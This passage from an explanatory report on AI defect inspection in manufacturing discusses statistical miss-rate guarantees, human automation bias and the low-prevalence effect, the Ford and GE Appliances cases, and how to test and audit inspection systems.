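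Only one of the five training runs passed Yang and Wang's statistical check on both this error and false alarms. They warn against picking the run that passes and relying on its certificate. Each check had up to a 10% chance of passing a bad system, so across five runs the chance of passing at least one bad system could be as high as 50%. A factory that tries several models or thresholds on the same few defects has the same problem, and needs to check its final choice on fresh defects.

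### Conformal thresholds on steel

Shen and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, applied conformal risk control to a network that outlines defects on steel. They used different shares of the NEU dataset, a standard collection of 1,800 images, for calibration:

| Limit on missed defect pixels | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2–9.1% |
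| 20% | 13.6–19.3% |
| 30% | 27.1–28.3% |

The method did what it should, but these figures are shares of defect pixels in each image, not shares of defective parts. If the network outlined the defects in nine images perfectly and missed a crack in the tenth altogether, the average share missed would be 10%. A factory would need to count whole defects, and would want far fewer than one in ten to escape.

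Calibration doesn't improve the underlying network. Before calibration, its recall was 45% on the NEU images and 25% on images from the steelmaker Severstal. Lowering the threshold finds more of the defects but also flags more defect-free steel.

Shen and Liu also claim a guarantee on the false discovery rate, the share of marked pixels that are not defective. This claim is shakier because Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof requires an error that never rises as the system marks more pixels. Missed pixels meet this condition, but the false discovery rate can rise. The measured rates stayed within the limits, so the method may work in practice even though the proof doesn't clearly apply.

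### Using explanations to flag likely misses

Another approach is to look for signs that a network has overlooked something. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of heatmap for each part that the network passes as good. Grad-CAM highlights the areas that count towards a given answer ("defect" or "good"). FullGrad highlights whatever stands out from the background, so its heatmap is much the same for both answers.

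If the network has missed a defect, FullGrad and the "defect" version of Grad-CAM tend to highlight the same spot. On a good part, they usually differ. The method measures how far two heatmaps overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, then calculates:

score = overlap of FullGrad with the "defect" map − overlap of FullGrad with the "good" map

A part that scores above 0.2 is suspicious. If the overlaps are 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the score is 0.4 and somebody should check the part.

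Dong and colleagues tested this on KolektorSDD2, a collection of surface images whose test set has 894 good and 110 defective examples. Their network missed 19 of the defects. Flagging every part on which the network was less than 95% confident caught two of these, so the network was confident in most of its misses. The heatmap score caught ten of the 19 but also flagged 64 of the 887 good parts that the network had passed.

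A stronger version first alters the picture slightly to make the network more likely to classify it as a defect, which brings out faint features. It caught 17 of the 19 misses, but the number of good parts cleared fell from 887 to 419. With a second network, it caught all 14 misses, but the number cleared fell from 881 to 250.

The comparison with the confidence filter is a little unfair, because that filter flagged only 13 good parts and a stricter one might have caught more of the misses. Still, catching more than half of the misses while flagging 7% of the good parts is a useful result.

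Whether the stronger version is worthwhile depends on the cost of checking. Suppose the same rates applied to the installed model on the imaginary line, which passes all 20 severe defects, and that the perfect $2 test is available:

| Parts held | Number held | Cost of tests | Severe escapes prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the heatmap score | 72,000 | $0.14 million | 10.5 | $5.1 million |
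| Flagged by the stronger version | 524,000 | $1.05 million | 17.9 | $7.9 million |
| Every part the model passes | 994,000 | $1.99 million | 20 | $8.0 million |

The stronger version is much better than the plain one, even though it flags more than half of the good parts. But testing every part is slightly better than either, so the flags are useful mainly when the factory can't test a million parts. The method also works only if at least one of the network's layers responded to the defect. If the defect left no trace in the image, neither heatmap can highlight it.

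### When filters for false alarms remove real defects

Factories more often add a second stage to remove flags. One example is the circuit-board model that filters out false calls. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* describes another, at a Bosch plant that makes fuel-injector needles.

Bosch's system photographs each needle from 18 angles. In a test on 380 needles, its two models caught all 104 defective ones but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones, or 57.6%. The system then applied ten fixed rules, taken from existing manufacturing standards, to filter out detections that didn't matter. This cut the false rejects to 30, or 10.9%, and the system still caught all 104 defective needles.

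The rules work well partly because they depend on where a mark is and what it is. They allow marks of up to 28 by 28 pixels over most of the lower part of the needle's seat. On the line where the needle seals, marks must be smaller than 18 by 18 pixels, and two such marks in one image are enough to reject the needle. This accounts for severity crudely, but it is much better than applying one limit to the whole surface.

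But another rule ignores any detection of 8 by 8 pixels or less, even if it is a dangerous crack. The model that examines the seat found only 37% of the marked defects in single test images, so the system relies on images of each defect from several angles. If a defect shows up in only one image and a rule discards that detection, the needle passes. The results on the 104 defective needles are reassuring only about the kinds of defect those needles had.

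Under the cost rule, a filter that removes false rejects saves money only if it passes very few severe defects. Suppose the imaginary factory uses the alternative model, which catches all 20 severe defects, and adds a filter that removes 4,000 of its 4,995 false rejects. This saves $40,000 per million parts. One severe escape costs $500,000, so the filter loses money if it passes more than one in 250 of the severe defects. The factory could instead hold those 4,000 parts for the $2 test. That would cost $8,000, leaving $32,000 of the saving, and any severe defect the filter wrongly dismissed would get a second check.

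## How people act on an AI's recommendation

The $2 test in the previous examples never made a mistake, but in many factories the further test is a person. This person is often expected to catch what the machine misses, which requires checking parts the machine has passed and being good at spotting defects that are almost never there. People struggle to spot such rare defects even when no machine is advising them.

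### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which volunteers said whether each image contained a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms.

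Trained professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) described an experiment in which researchers mixed 100 breast-cancer screening cases, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which cases belonged to it, and they missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as the radiologists' normal error rate, because the important result was the difference between the two figures.

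Even a prevalence of 1% is 500 times that of severe defects on the imaginary line. The closest evidence for much rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 "ultra-rare" items, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The data cover millions of searches, according to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*.

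Players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared, so finding many common items did not keep them alert for the rare ones. An inspector who checks 500 parts a day on the imaginary line would see a minor defect every other day and a severe one about every 100 working days. If inspectors adjust as the players did, finding minor defects regularly would not keep them alert for severe ones.

Players have less at stake than inspectors, so the game's 27% detection rate does not predict how inspectors would perform. If the same rate applied, a person checking every part would miss about 15 of the 20 severe defects. Those defects are 75 times rarer than the game's cutoff for "ultra-rare".

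### Why rare targets get missed

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon. They may also demand more evidence before calling something a target, or look for features they have come to expect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a T or an O among 24 letter-like shapes. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in about 18% of the trials that had one, so in roughly another 14% they looked at it but did not report it.

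Telling inspectors to look everywhere would therefore address only some of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering". Other misses are response errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people can get into the habit of answering "no target" and do so too quickly. In some experiments, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer, so an inspection station should at least let inspectors undo theirs.

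Most other remedies have had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues review attempts to show people which areas they had not yet looked at, split the display in half, and make people wait before answering. None of these got rid of the effect. Having two people search gave mixed results.

The effect did disappear when people were told to pick the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. But this method produces a suspect in every image, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the suspect was a real target. A factory could use this method only if it had a reliable test to determine whether each suspect was a real defect.

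### Inserting known defects

The most promising remedy is to insert extra targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched 250 images for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. In another round, the researchers added 50 images. About half the students saw these spread throughout the search, and all of them contained a T. The rest saw them in a block halfway through, and half of them contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they had without the additions, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the eye-tracking experiment, inserted targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

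In a larger experiment, 160 students searched for two kinds of target. When every inserted target was of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Seeding defects can therefore help inspectors find known but rare defects, but it probably won't help them find a defect that nobody has thought to seed. This is also the main weakness of training a classifier on artificial defects.

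The number of inserted targets was also large. When they were spread throughout, they made up a sixth of all images and raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. A factory that copied this would spend a sixth of its inspections on seeded parts or images, and it would need a foolproof way to remove the seeded parts before shipping.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and these bursts also increased false alarms. On the imaginary line, the extra false alarms would usually be acceptable, since one severe escape costs as much as 50,000 false rejects.

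### Automation bias

None of these searchers had a machine advising them. Such advice adds another problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of one's own judgement. An inspector may overlook a defect because the machine did not flag it, or reject a good part because the machine flagged it.

This habit would be easy to acquire on the imaginary line. The installed model accepts 994,025 parts, of which 40 are defective, so 99.996% of its "accept" recommendations are right. An inspector who checked those parts would find about one defect in every 25,000, and half of those defects would be minor, so agreeing with the model every time would look like good judgement for months.

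Inspectors also learn to distrust the same model's flags, because about five out of six are false. They come to trust the model when it passes a part and overrule it when it rejects one, and both habits let defects through.

An AI also changes how common defects are among the parts a person checks. The alternative model flags 5,915 parts. Nearly 16% are defective, which is enough to keep an inspector alert, but only 20, or one in 296, have a severe defect. If inspectors adjust separately to the prevalence of each kind of defect, as the Airport Scanner players did, they may find the minor defects and still miss a severe one.

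### Two checks that each miss 10%

Suppose a machine and a person each miss 10% of severe defects. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Much of the confidence in human review is based on this calculation. It holds only if the person examines every part without being influenced by the machine, and the factory rejects any part that either of them flags.

The table shows what happens under other arrangements on the imaginary line.

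| What the person does | Severe defects missed | Severe escapes per million parts | Cost of those escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2 | $1.0 million |
| Checks every part independently, and either can reject | 1% | 0.2 | $0.1 million |
| Checks every part, but agrees whenever the machine accepts | 10% | 2 | $1.0 million |
| Checks only flagged parts, and can clear them | 19% | 3.8 | $1.9 million |

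The last arrangement catches fewer defects than the machine would alone. The inspector never sees the 10% of defects that the machine misses, and mistakenly clears a tenth of the 90% it flags. Factories still choose this arrangement because it reduces false rejects. The operators on the circuit-board lines described earlier work this way.

As with a software filter for false alarms, this saves money only if the inspector clears very few severe defects. With the alternative model, even an inspector who cleared every false reject would save money only if they cleared no more than about one in 200 of the severe defects. By comparison, the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers under favourable conditions.

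Even a person who never sees the machine's verdict may miss the same defects, simply because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose nine-tenths of severe defects are easy, and each check misses 2% of them. The other tenth are faint or partly hidden, and each check misses 82% of those. Each check then misses 10% overall:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

But the share that both miss is:

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068

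That is 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that independence would give, although neither check influenced the other.

A person who looks twice can also miss the same thing both times. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays on two occasions. In displays that paired two kinds of target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random. The experiment didn't measure how often a person and a machine miss the same defects, but they probably often do when both rely on the same photograph. If a crack is half a pixel wide in the photograph, a second viewer adds little protection. An electrical test, or a person examining the actual part under a lamp, would have a better chance of catching it.

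### What the reviewer should see, and when

Based on the arithmetic, it is better for the inspector to judge a part before seeing the machine's verdict. Once the inspector has recorded an answer, the software can show its score and heatmap, and the inspector can look again wherever they disagree. This order keeps the heatmap from steering the first look. Becker and colleagues found that inserted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, and a bright patch on a heatmap might well draw them more strongly.

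Inspectors can sometimes tell from the queue itself whether the AI flagged a part. If they see only flagged parts or only accepted parts, they know how the AI classified each one. Mixing the two hides this information but makes defects rarer. A queue with equal numbers of flagged and accepted parts would have about half as many defects per part as a queue of only flagged parts. Adding seeded defects could make up the difference, at least for the kinds of defect the factory knows about.

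Clearing a part should also be harder than rejecting it. A sensible rule would let inspectors reject any part on their own but require a further test to clear one that the machine had flagged as possibly severe. If the inspector's independent check falsely rejected another 0.5% of parts, the roughly 5,000 extra good parts rejected would cost $50,000, a tenth of the cost of one severe escape.

Independently checking a million parts at five seconds each would take one person about 1,400 hours, and their attention would wander long before the end. Most factories will therefore have to reserve independent review for the stages or products where a missed defect does the most harm. For the rest, it is more honest to describe the machine as the only inspection than to count an inspector who sees only the parts the machine flags.

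### The Los Alamos review tool

Szklarzewski and colleagues built software for Los Alamos National Laboratory to combine a detector with an inspector. Previously, inspectors opened each photograph in an ordinary image viewer and typed their observations and decisions into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet did not record where in the image they had seen a defect, which made it hard to compare inspectors.

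The new tool has three modules. AnnoMate lets inspectors outline defects and record their decisions. MicroSentryAI runs a detector, displays a heatmap of suspicious areas, and uses a separate model to draw a sharper outline around each one. The inspector then accepts, rejects or adjusts each outline and separately confirms the decision about the whole part. The third module measures how well two sets of outlines agree, such as an inspector's and the machine's.

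The inspector makes the final decision on each part separately from reviewing the suggested outlines. This is a good feature, because the inspector can dismiss every outline and still reject the part. But it protects against defects the machine misses only if the inspector searches the areas the heatmap does not highlight. The best detectors in the laboratory's own tests missed 6 of 48 defective parts.

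Inspectors can also adjust the detector's threshold from the same screen. This helps when false alarms clutter the heatmap, but a tired inspector could use it to hide faint defects. The laboratory also plans to retrain its models on finished inspections, so a defective part that both the detector and the inspector missed could enter the next training set labeled as good.

Szklarzewski and colleagues did not measure whether the tool changed the number of defects inspectors missed. It was in initial testing when they wrote, and they left its effects on inspection time, consistency and the training of new inspectors to future work. The software seems well suited to a study of missed defects, because inspectors could mark a set of images in AnnoMate before seeing the heatmaps, then review them again with MicroSentryAI. Comparing the two reviews would show which defects the heatmaps helped inspectors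 find and which correct judgements inspectors abandoned.

### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives said the company had relied too heavily on automation to improve quality. In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Vice president of vehicle hardware engineering Charles Poon said Ford had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

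Ford added 350 engineers over three years and kept its AI, so the many headlines saying that it rehired them to replace AI are misleading. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) describes the engineers as rehired, newly hired or promoted. *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) quotes a statement in which Ford said that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one of the company's vision systems uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check things such as hoses and electrical connections.

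Accounts also differ on why experienced engineers had left. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) attributes the departures to AI. Stan says they left before passing on what they knew, and that Poon was vague about why. Ford did cut several hundred engineers and other salaried staff in June 2023, but *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (Michigan Public, 2023) linked those cuts to costs and the move to electric vehicles. It isn't clear how many of the people who left then are among the 350.

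More importantly for inspection, the reports don't identify the defects that the automated systems missed. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* says that Ford's cameras missed defects that experienced staff caught, but Bloomberg's account, as reprinted, does not make that claim. The engineers do much of their work before there is anything to photograph. They run design reviews and look for possible failures before parts reach the factory, and they also train younger staff and improve the AI tools. The case is therefore better evidence that Ford's tools lacked expert knowledge than that its cameras let dangerous parts through.

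Ford's quality ranking rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership, against an industry average of 175 (JD Power, 2026). We can't tell from the ranking whether the engineers caused the improvement. The ranking is also a poor measure of rare, severe defects. Better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement that year, while a defect in 20 cars per million adds only 0.002 problems per 100 vehicles.

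Recalls are a closer measure of severe defects that quality control misses, and Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States when it topped the ranking. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator and expected them to fall. That is plausible, since many recalls concern cars built years earlier, but it also means the results of the new approach won't be clear for some time.

### GE Appliances and the cost of stopping a line

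GE Appliances reports a better experience. For *'It can outthink me'* (2026), NPR visited the company's plant in LaFayette, Georgia, where cameras check appliances on the assembly line. If a camera detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music until somebody comes. Bill Good, the vice president of manufacturing, estimates that each percentage point of improvement in the company's performance saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year.

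Stopping the line, rather than adding a part to a queue, makes staff deal with the problem at once and lets them look for its cause while the evidence is fresh. Cameras are also well suited to detecting a wrong gasket, because it is visible and engineers can describe it in advance.

But Good puts the cost of a halted assembly line at $300 to $500 a minute, so a two-minute false alarm could cost $1,000, compared with $10 for a false reject on the imaginary line. If an escape costs $500,000, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of a severe defect exceeds about 0.2%, which is 100 times the threshold for rejecting a part. A factory with this design might do better to stop the line only for likely defects and set doubtful parts aside without stopping.

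NPR gives no miss rate for the cameras. The savings could come from less scrap, fewer breakdowns and faster repairs even if the cameras caught no severe defects. Ford's vision system likewise alerts an operator when it detects a problem. At both companies, staff respond to problems the machines detect, and the public accounts don't show who, if anyone, looks for problems the machines miss.

### Language models as advisers

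Language models can influence quality decisions without inspecting any parts. At GE Appliances, plant managers receive AI-generated reports on likely problems and how to solve them. The company has also used Google's Gemini Enterprise to build an assistant that looks for patterns in customer feedback, according to Assembly Magazine. This could shorten the time between the first complaints and a fix. But it can't keep the first defective product from reaching a customer, and even one is unacceptable if the defect starts fires.

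A language model could help earlier by drafting the list of possible failures for a failure mode and effects analysis. This seems a better use of the model than having it clear parts. Engineers would lose a few minutes on a bad suggestion, but a good one might lead them to test for something they had overlooked.

Engineers should write their own list before reading the model's draft, then compare the two. If they start from the draft, they may correct its entries and never think of what it left out. The order of work matters in inspection for the same reason.

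The comparison can also give a rough estimate of what both lists missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals by catching and marking them:

estimated number of failure modes = experts' entries × model's entries ÷ shared entries

If the experts list 40 failures, the model lists 50, and 32 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 32, or about 62. The two lists together contain 58, so about four failures are on neither. As with two inspections, the estimate assumes that the lists are independent. A language model that learned from the same manuals and recall reports the experts have read will tend to leave out the same failures, so the true number missing will be higher.

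Overall agreement can also hide poor performance on severe failures. In this example, the model found 80% of the experts' entries. If five of those entries are severe and the model found three of them, it found only 60% of the failures that matter most.

A fair test should also require the model to be specific. Almost anyone could write "internal short circuit" on a list of battery failures, but an inspector needs to know to look for a torn anode tab and a folded separator in the same cell. The Bolt would make a poor test case because its recall is probably in a current model's training data. A factory could instead use failures from its private records and give the model only the documents that engineers had before they discovered each failure.

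A language model might add the most by examining combinations of failures. A list of 60 single failures contains 1,770 possible pairs, far too many for engineers to discuss in a meeting. A model could go through them all and suggest a few dozen that might be dangerous together. Engineers would still have to check its reasoning, and Poon's account of Ford is a reason not to expect design documents alone to contain what experienced people know.

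Advice on whether to release a finished batch is riskier. A batch of 10,000 parts from the imaginary line has an 18% chance of containing at least one severe defect, and the expected cost of severe escapes is $100,000. If the installed model inspected the batch, the records will show no severe defects. A language model that reads those records may write a confident, well-argued recommendation to release the batch, but the chance of a severe defect will still be 18%. The language model could still help find reasons to hold a batch, such as a small shift in the test readings that nobody had connected with a technician's note about a new supplier.

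## Measuring the miss rate before and after deployment

A batch record can list no severe defects because there were none or because the inspection missed them. The factory needs to know the inspection's miss rate to tell which is more likely. Before installing an inspection system, the factory can estimate that rate by running items with known defects through the system and counting how many pass.

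### How many defects a test needs

Suppose an inspection catches 90% of severe defects. The chance that it catches all of n test defects is 0.9^n, or 5.2% for 28 defects and 4.7% for 29. A worse inspection is even less likely to get through without a miss. If the inspection catches all 29, the factory can therefore be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such defects. The general formula is:

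n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(detection rate to be shown)

Showing a detection rate of 99% takes 299 defects, the same number as for the Neyman-Pearson cap on misses. A test can allow a few misses if it uses more defects:

| Misses allowed | Defects needed to show 90% detection | Defects needed to show 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The factory has to pick a row before testing. If it starts with 29 defects and extends the test to 46 after a single miss, an inspection that catches only 90% of defects gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to 7.2%.

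Good systems can fail these tests too. An inspection that catches 99% of defects would miss at least one, and so fail, about 25% of the time in the 29-defect test and about 95% of the time in the 299-defect test. To pass reliably, an inspection needs a miss rate much lower than the one the factory hopes to show.

On the imaginary line, the alternative model caught all 20 severe defects. That shows only that it catches at least 86% of such defects, so it could still miss 2.8 per million parts, at a cost of $1.4 million. Collecting 299 severe defects would take about 15 million parts, so most factories will have to use seeded defects instead, and the result will apply only to defects like the ones they seeded.

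### What six misses in 96 can show

*A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (Zheng, Fu and Chen, 2025) tests a one-class detector on the coated sensors that measure the power of medical and industrial lasers. Heat and scratches can damage the coating and make the readings wrong. The detector missed 6 of 96 defective sensors, or 6.25%.

A confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit such a result. Here the 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 13.1%, so the upper limit is nearly six times the lower. The chance of six or fewer misses would be 2.5% if the true rate were 13.1%, and the chance of six or more would be 2.5% if it were 2.3%.

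The real miss rate may be towards the upper end of the range. Zheng and colleagues used the detector threshold with the best F1, and finding that threshold requires labelled defects. If they used the same 96 sensors to find it, the detector would probably have a higher miss rate on new ones. They also report that the detector passed 89.3% of good sensors, but their counts, 210 out of 270, give 77.8%.

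The average miss rate doesn't show which kinds of defects were missed. Zheng and colleagues sorted the defects into eight types, and they attribute the six misses mainly to very faint thermal damage or to defects near the edge of the sensor. With 96 sensors, there are 12 examples of each type on average. If all six misses were in one type with 12 examples, its miss rate would be 50%, with an interval from 21% to 79%. Even for a type with 12 examples and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

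Severe defects need a separate count for the same reason. If the imaginary factory tests 299 defects in their natural proportions, only about six will be severe. Catching all 299 would establish a detection rate of at least 99% overall, but only at least 61% for severe defects.

Measuring detection separately for each type of defect requires a much larger test. For a product with 20 types, the factory needs 299 defects of each type to show 99% detection type by type. Even then, if the inspection falls just short of 99% on every type, there is a 64% chance that at least one type passes by luck. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, the factory would need 597 of each, or nearly 12,000 defects. It makes more sense to reserve this stricter test for the few types that could hurt somebody.

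A detection rate can't be assessed without the number of defects it is based on. *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring* (Harjuhahto, Harjuhahto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cable scanner found 100% of the defects in new samples with no false alarms, but doesn't give the number of defects. The true miss rate could be as high as 26% if there were ten, but only about 1% if there were 300.

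Photographing the same defects repeatedly doesn't help either. Ten photographs of each of 30 cracks give 300 images of only 30 cracks, and a detector that misses a crack in one photograph will probably miss it in others.

### Probability-of-detection curves

Even within one type of defect, large ones are usually easier to find than small ones. Aerospace engineers describe this with a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of size a:

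POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × ln a))

This is a logistic curve in which b₀ sets where it rises and b₁ sets how steeply. With sizes in millimetres, b₀ = 2.77 and b₁ = 4, the inspection finds 6% of flaws at 0.25 mm, 50% at 0.5 mm, 90% at 0.87 mm and 99.6% at 2 mm.

To fit the curve, engineers make test pieces with flaws of known sizes and mix them with flawless pieces, which are used to measure the false alarm rate. They run the inspection, record each flaw as found or missed, and choose the b₀ and b₁ that make those results most likely. Most of the flaws should be of a size that the inspection finds only some of the time, because flaws that it always finds help little in estimating where the curve falls.

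The fitted curve is only an estimate, so engineers usually quote a more cautious size, known as a90/95. This is the size at which they can be 95% confident that the inspection finds at least 90% of flaws. They calculate a lower limit for the curve:

lower limit of log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × ln a − 1.645 × standard error

A 90% chance corresponds to log-odds of 2.20. In the example, the log-odds at 1.1 mm are 3.15. If the standard error there is 0.58, the lower limit is 2.20, so a90/95 is 1.1 mm, compared with a best estimate of 0.87 mm. More test pieces would bring the two values closer together.

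For safety, the largest flaw the inspection might miss matters more than the smallest flaw it can find, and a90/95 is easily misread as the latter. In the example, the inspection still misses about one 2 mm flaw in 250.

The same method works for an AI inspection, since the curve needs only defect sizes and inspection results. Harjuhahto and colleagues already have most of what they would need to draw one. Their scanner measures the dimensions of each defect, from a burnt particle 0.6 mm wide and 0.06 mm high to a patch 9 mm wide, and their training library is sorted by size. A cable maker would learn far more from a curve than from a single detection rate.

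But the curve's main assumption, that larger flaws are easier to find, can fail for AI detectors. For example, SuperADD finds tiny defects in rice but often misses empty vials. A test of an AI system should therefore include some very large defects, even though a human inspector could hardly miss them. The seeded flaws also have to come from different pieces than those used in training, and preferably be made by a different method, or the model may just recognise the marks of a particular tool. Testers need to measure the curve again after the model is retrained.

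### Planning for flaws in jet-engine discs

Jet engine makers assume that inspection will miss some flaws, and they design for it. If a disc that holds an engine's blades breaks, "Containment Is Not an Option", according to a research briefing by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022). The discs spin so fast that the engine casing can't be relied on to hold the pieces.

One cause of such failures is hard alpha, a brittle flaw that can form when titanium is melted. In 1989 a disc with this flaw broke apart on an airliner, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people.

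The FAA's guidance on titanium discs, *Damage Tolerance for High Energy Turbine Engine Rotors* (2017), includes standard curves for how often hard alpha flaws of different sizes occur. It also includes default probabilities of detection, which the FAA (2022) defines as averages for various types and sizes of flaw under good inspection practice. Another FAA report uses newer data to update the curves for ultrasonic inspection of titanium billets, the blocks of metal from which discs are made.

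With these curves, engineers can estimate the risk that remains after inspection. In simplified form:

risk of failure = chance of a flaw × chance that inspection misses it × chance that the missed flaw breaks the disc

Suppose one disc in 100,000 has a flaw, inspection misses 30% of flaws, and one missed flaw in 50 grows into a crack that breaks the disc before the disc is retired. Each disc then has a 6 in 100 million chance of breaking from a missed flaw. The real calculation covers many flaw sizes and locations and models how a crack grows with each flight. The FAA's guidance on hard alpha includes this calculation both with and without further inspections in service.

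The engineers compare the result with a fixed limit called the design target risk. If the risk is too high, they can improve inspection, use cleaner metal, reduce the stress on the disc or retire it earlier.

The imaginary factory could do the same. Without inspection, its 20 severe defects cost $10 million per million parts. If a small fuse made 90% of them harmless, the cost would fall to $1 million, the same as if an inspection caught 90%. The fuse would be worth adding if it cost less than $9 per part, and it could also protect against some defects that no inspector has heard of.

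This approach works best for a known flaw with a known frequency. The FAA's briefing lists four disc failures with four different causes: hard alpha, a badly drilled hole, a flaw in a nickel disc in 2016, and fatigue in a titanium disc in 2017. Even a careful calculation for hard alpha doesn't cover the other three causes. After the 2016 failure, an Aerospace Industries Association team studied inspections for flaws beneath the surface of discs in service. The team needed data from across the industry because no single company sees enough of these rare failures.

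### Auditing the parts that pass

Once a system is running, the only direct way to count its misses is to re-examine parts it has accepted. The installed model on the imaginary line passes all 20 severe defects, so a random audit must cover about 150,000 accepted parts to have a 95% chance of finding one. Using the perfect $2 test, the audit would cost $300,000, which is less than the cost of a single severe escape.

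If the audit found no severe defects, it would show only that severe escapes are probably below 20 ppm, which is the rate with no inspection at all. If the model caught 90% of severe defects, leaving two escapes per million, an audit would need 1.5 million parts to have the same chance of finding one. A random audit can therefore reveal a very bad inspection, but it is unlikely to be large enough to show that the inspection works well.

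A targeted audit concentrates on parts more likely to be defective, such as those that scored just below the threshold, were made soon after a tool change, or caused two detectors to disagree. Suppose half of the 20 escapes are among the 50,000 accepted parts with the highest scores. Auditing 15,000 of those parts gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one escape, for a tenth of the cost.

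Targeting misses any defect that looks perfectly normal to the model, so some of the audit should stay random. To estimate the total number of escapes, the factory then has to correct for the different chances of selection:

estimated escapes = sum over the defects found of (1 ÷ chance of auditing that part)

If the factory audits 30% of the high-scoring parts and finds three severe defects, it should count them as ten. If it audits 1% of the other parts and finds one, it should count that defect as 100, which makes the estimate very uncertain. A severe defect with a low score is also an important warning that the model can't recognise something.

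Seeded parts give a quicker check. In *Trust, but verify*, an article on food inspection, Santoshi Muriki argues that an AI doing the job of a critical control point (a step on which food safety depends) should be validated like one. A factory could send ten seeded parts through the line on each of three shifts. If the same ten parts are reused on every shift, this mainly tests whether the camera and software still work. Thirty different parts would also be enough to show 90% detection of the seeded kind of defect each day.

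### Warranty claims, traceability and containment

Customers find only some of the escapes, and finding them takes time. If one in ten severe escapes fails during its first year, the 20 in a million parts will produce about two claims in that year. A factory that used claims to count its escapes would underestimate them by a factor of ten.

Each confirmed claim is still valuable because it identifies a real defect that the inspection missed. If the factory kept the original image, engineers can check whether the defect was visible, what score the image got and whether a new model would catch the defect. This requires traceability, meaning records that link each part to its image, score, threshold, software version, materials and machine. At one megabyte per image, the images of a million parts take up only a terabyte, so there is little reason to delete them while the parts are still in use.

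*Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran, 2025) proposes something similar for sterile medical device packaging. The system sends a summary of each image to a central computer, along with the time, the batch and the identity of the unit.

Traceability also makes containment cheaper. Containment means finding and holding every part that might share a newly discovered defect. If a worn tool caused the defect and has made 20,000 parts since it was last replaced, testing those parts costs $40,000. Without records of which tool made which part, the factory might have to test all one million parts, at a cost of $2 million.

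A narrow search is risky if the cause is uncertain, as General Motors learned when a Bolt outside its second recall caught fire. It is safer to hold too many parts at first and release them as evidence comes in.

### Drift

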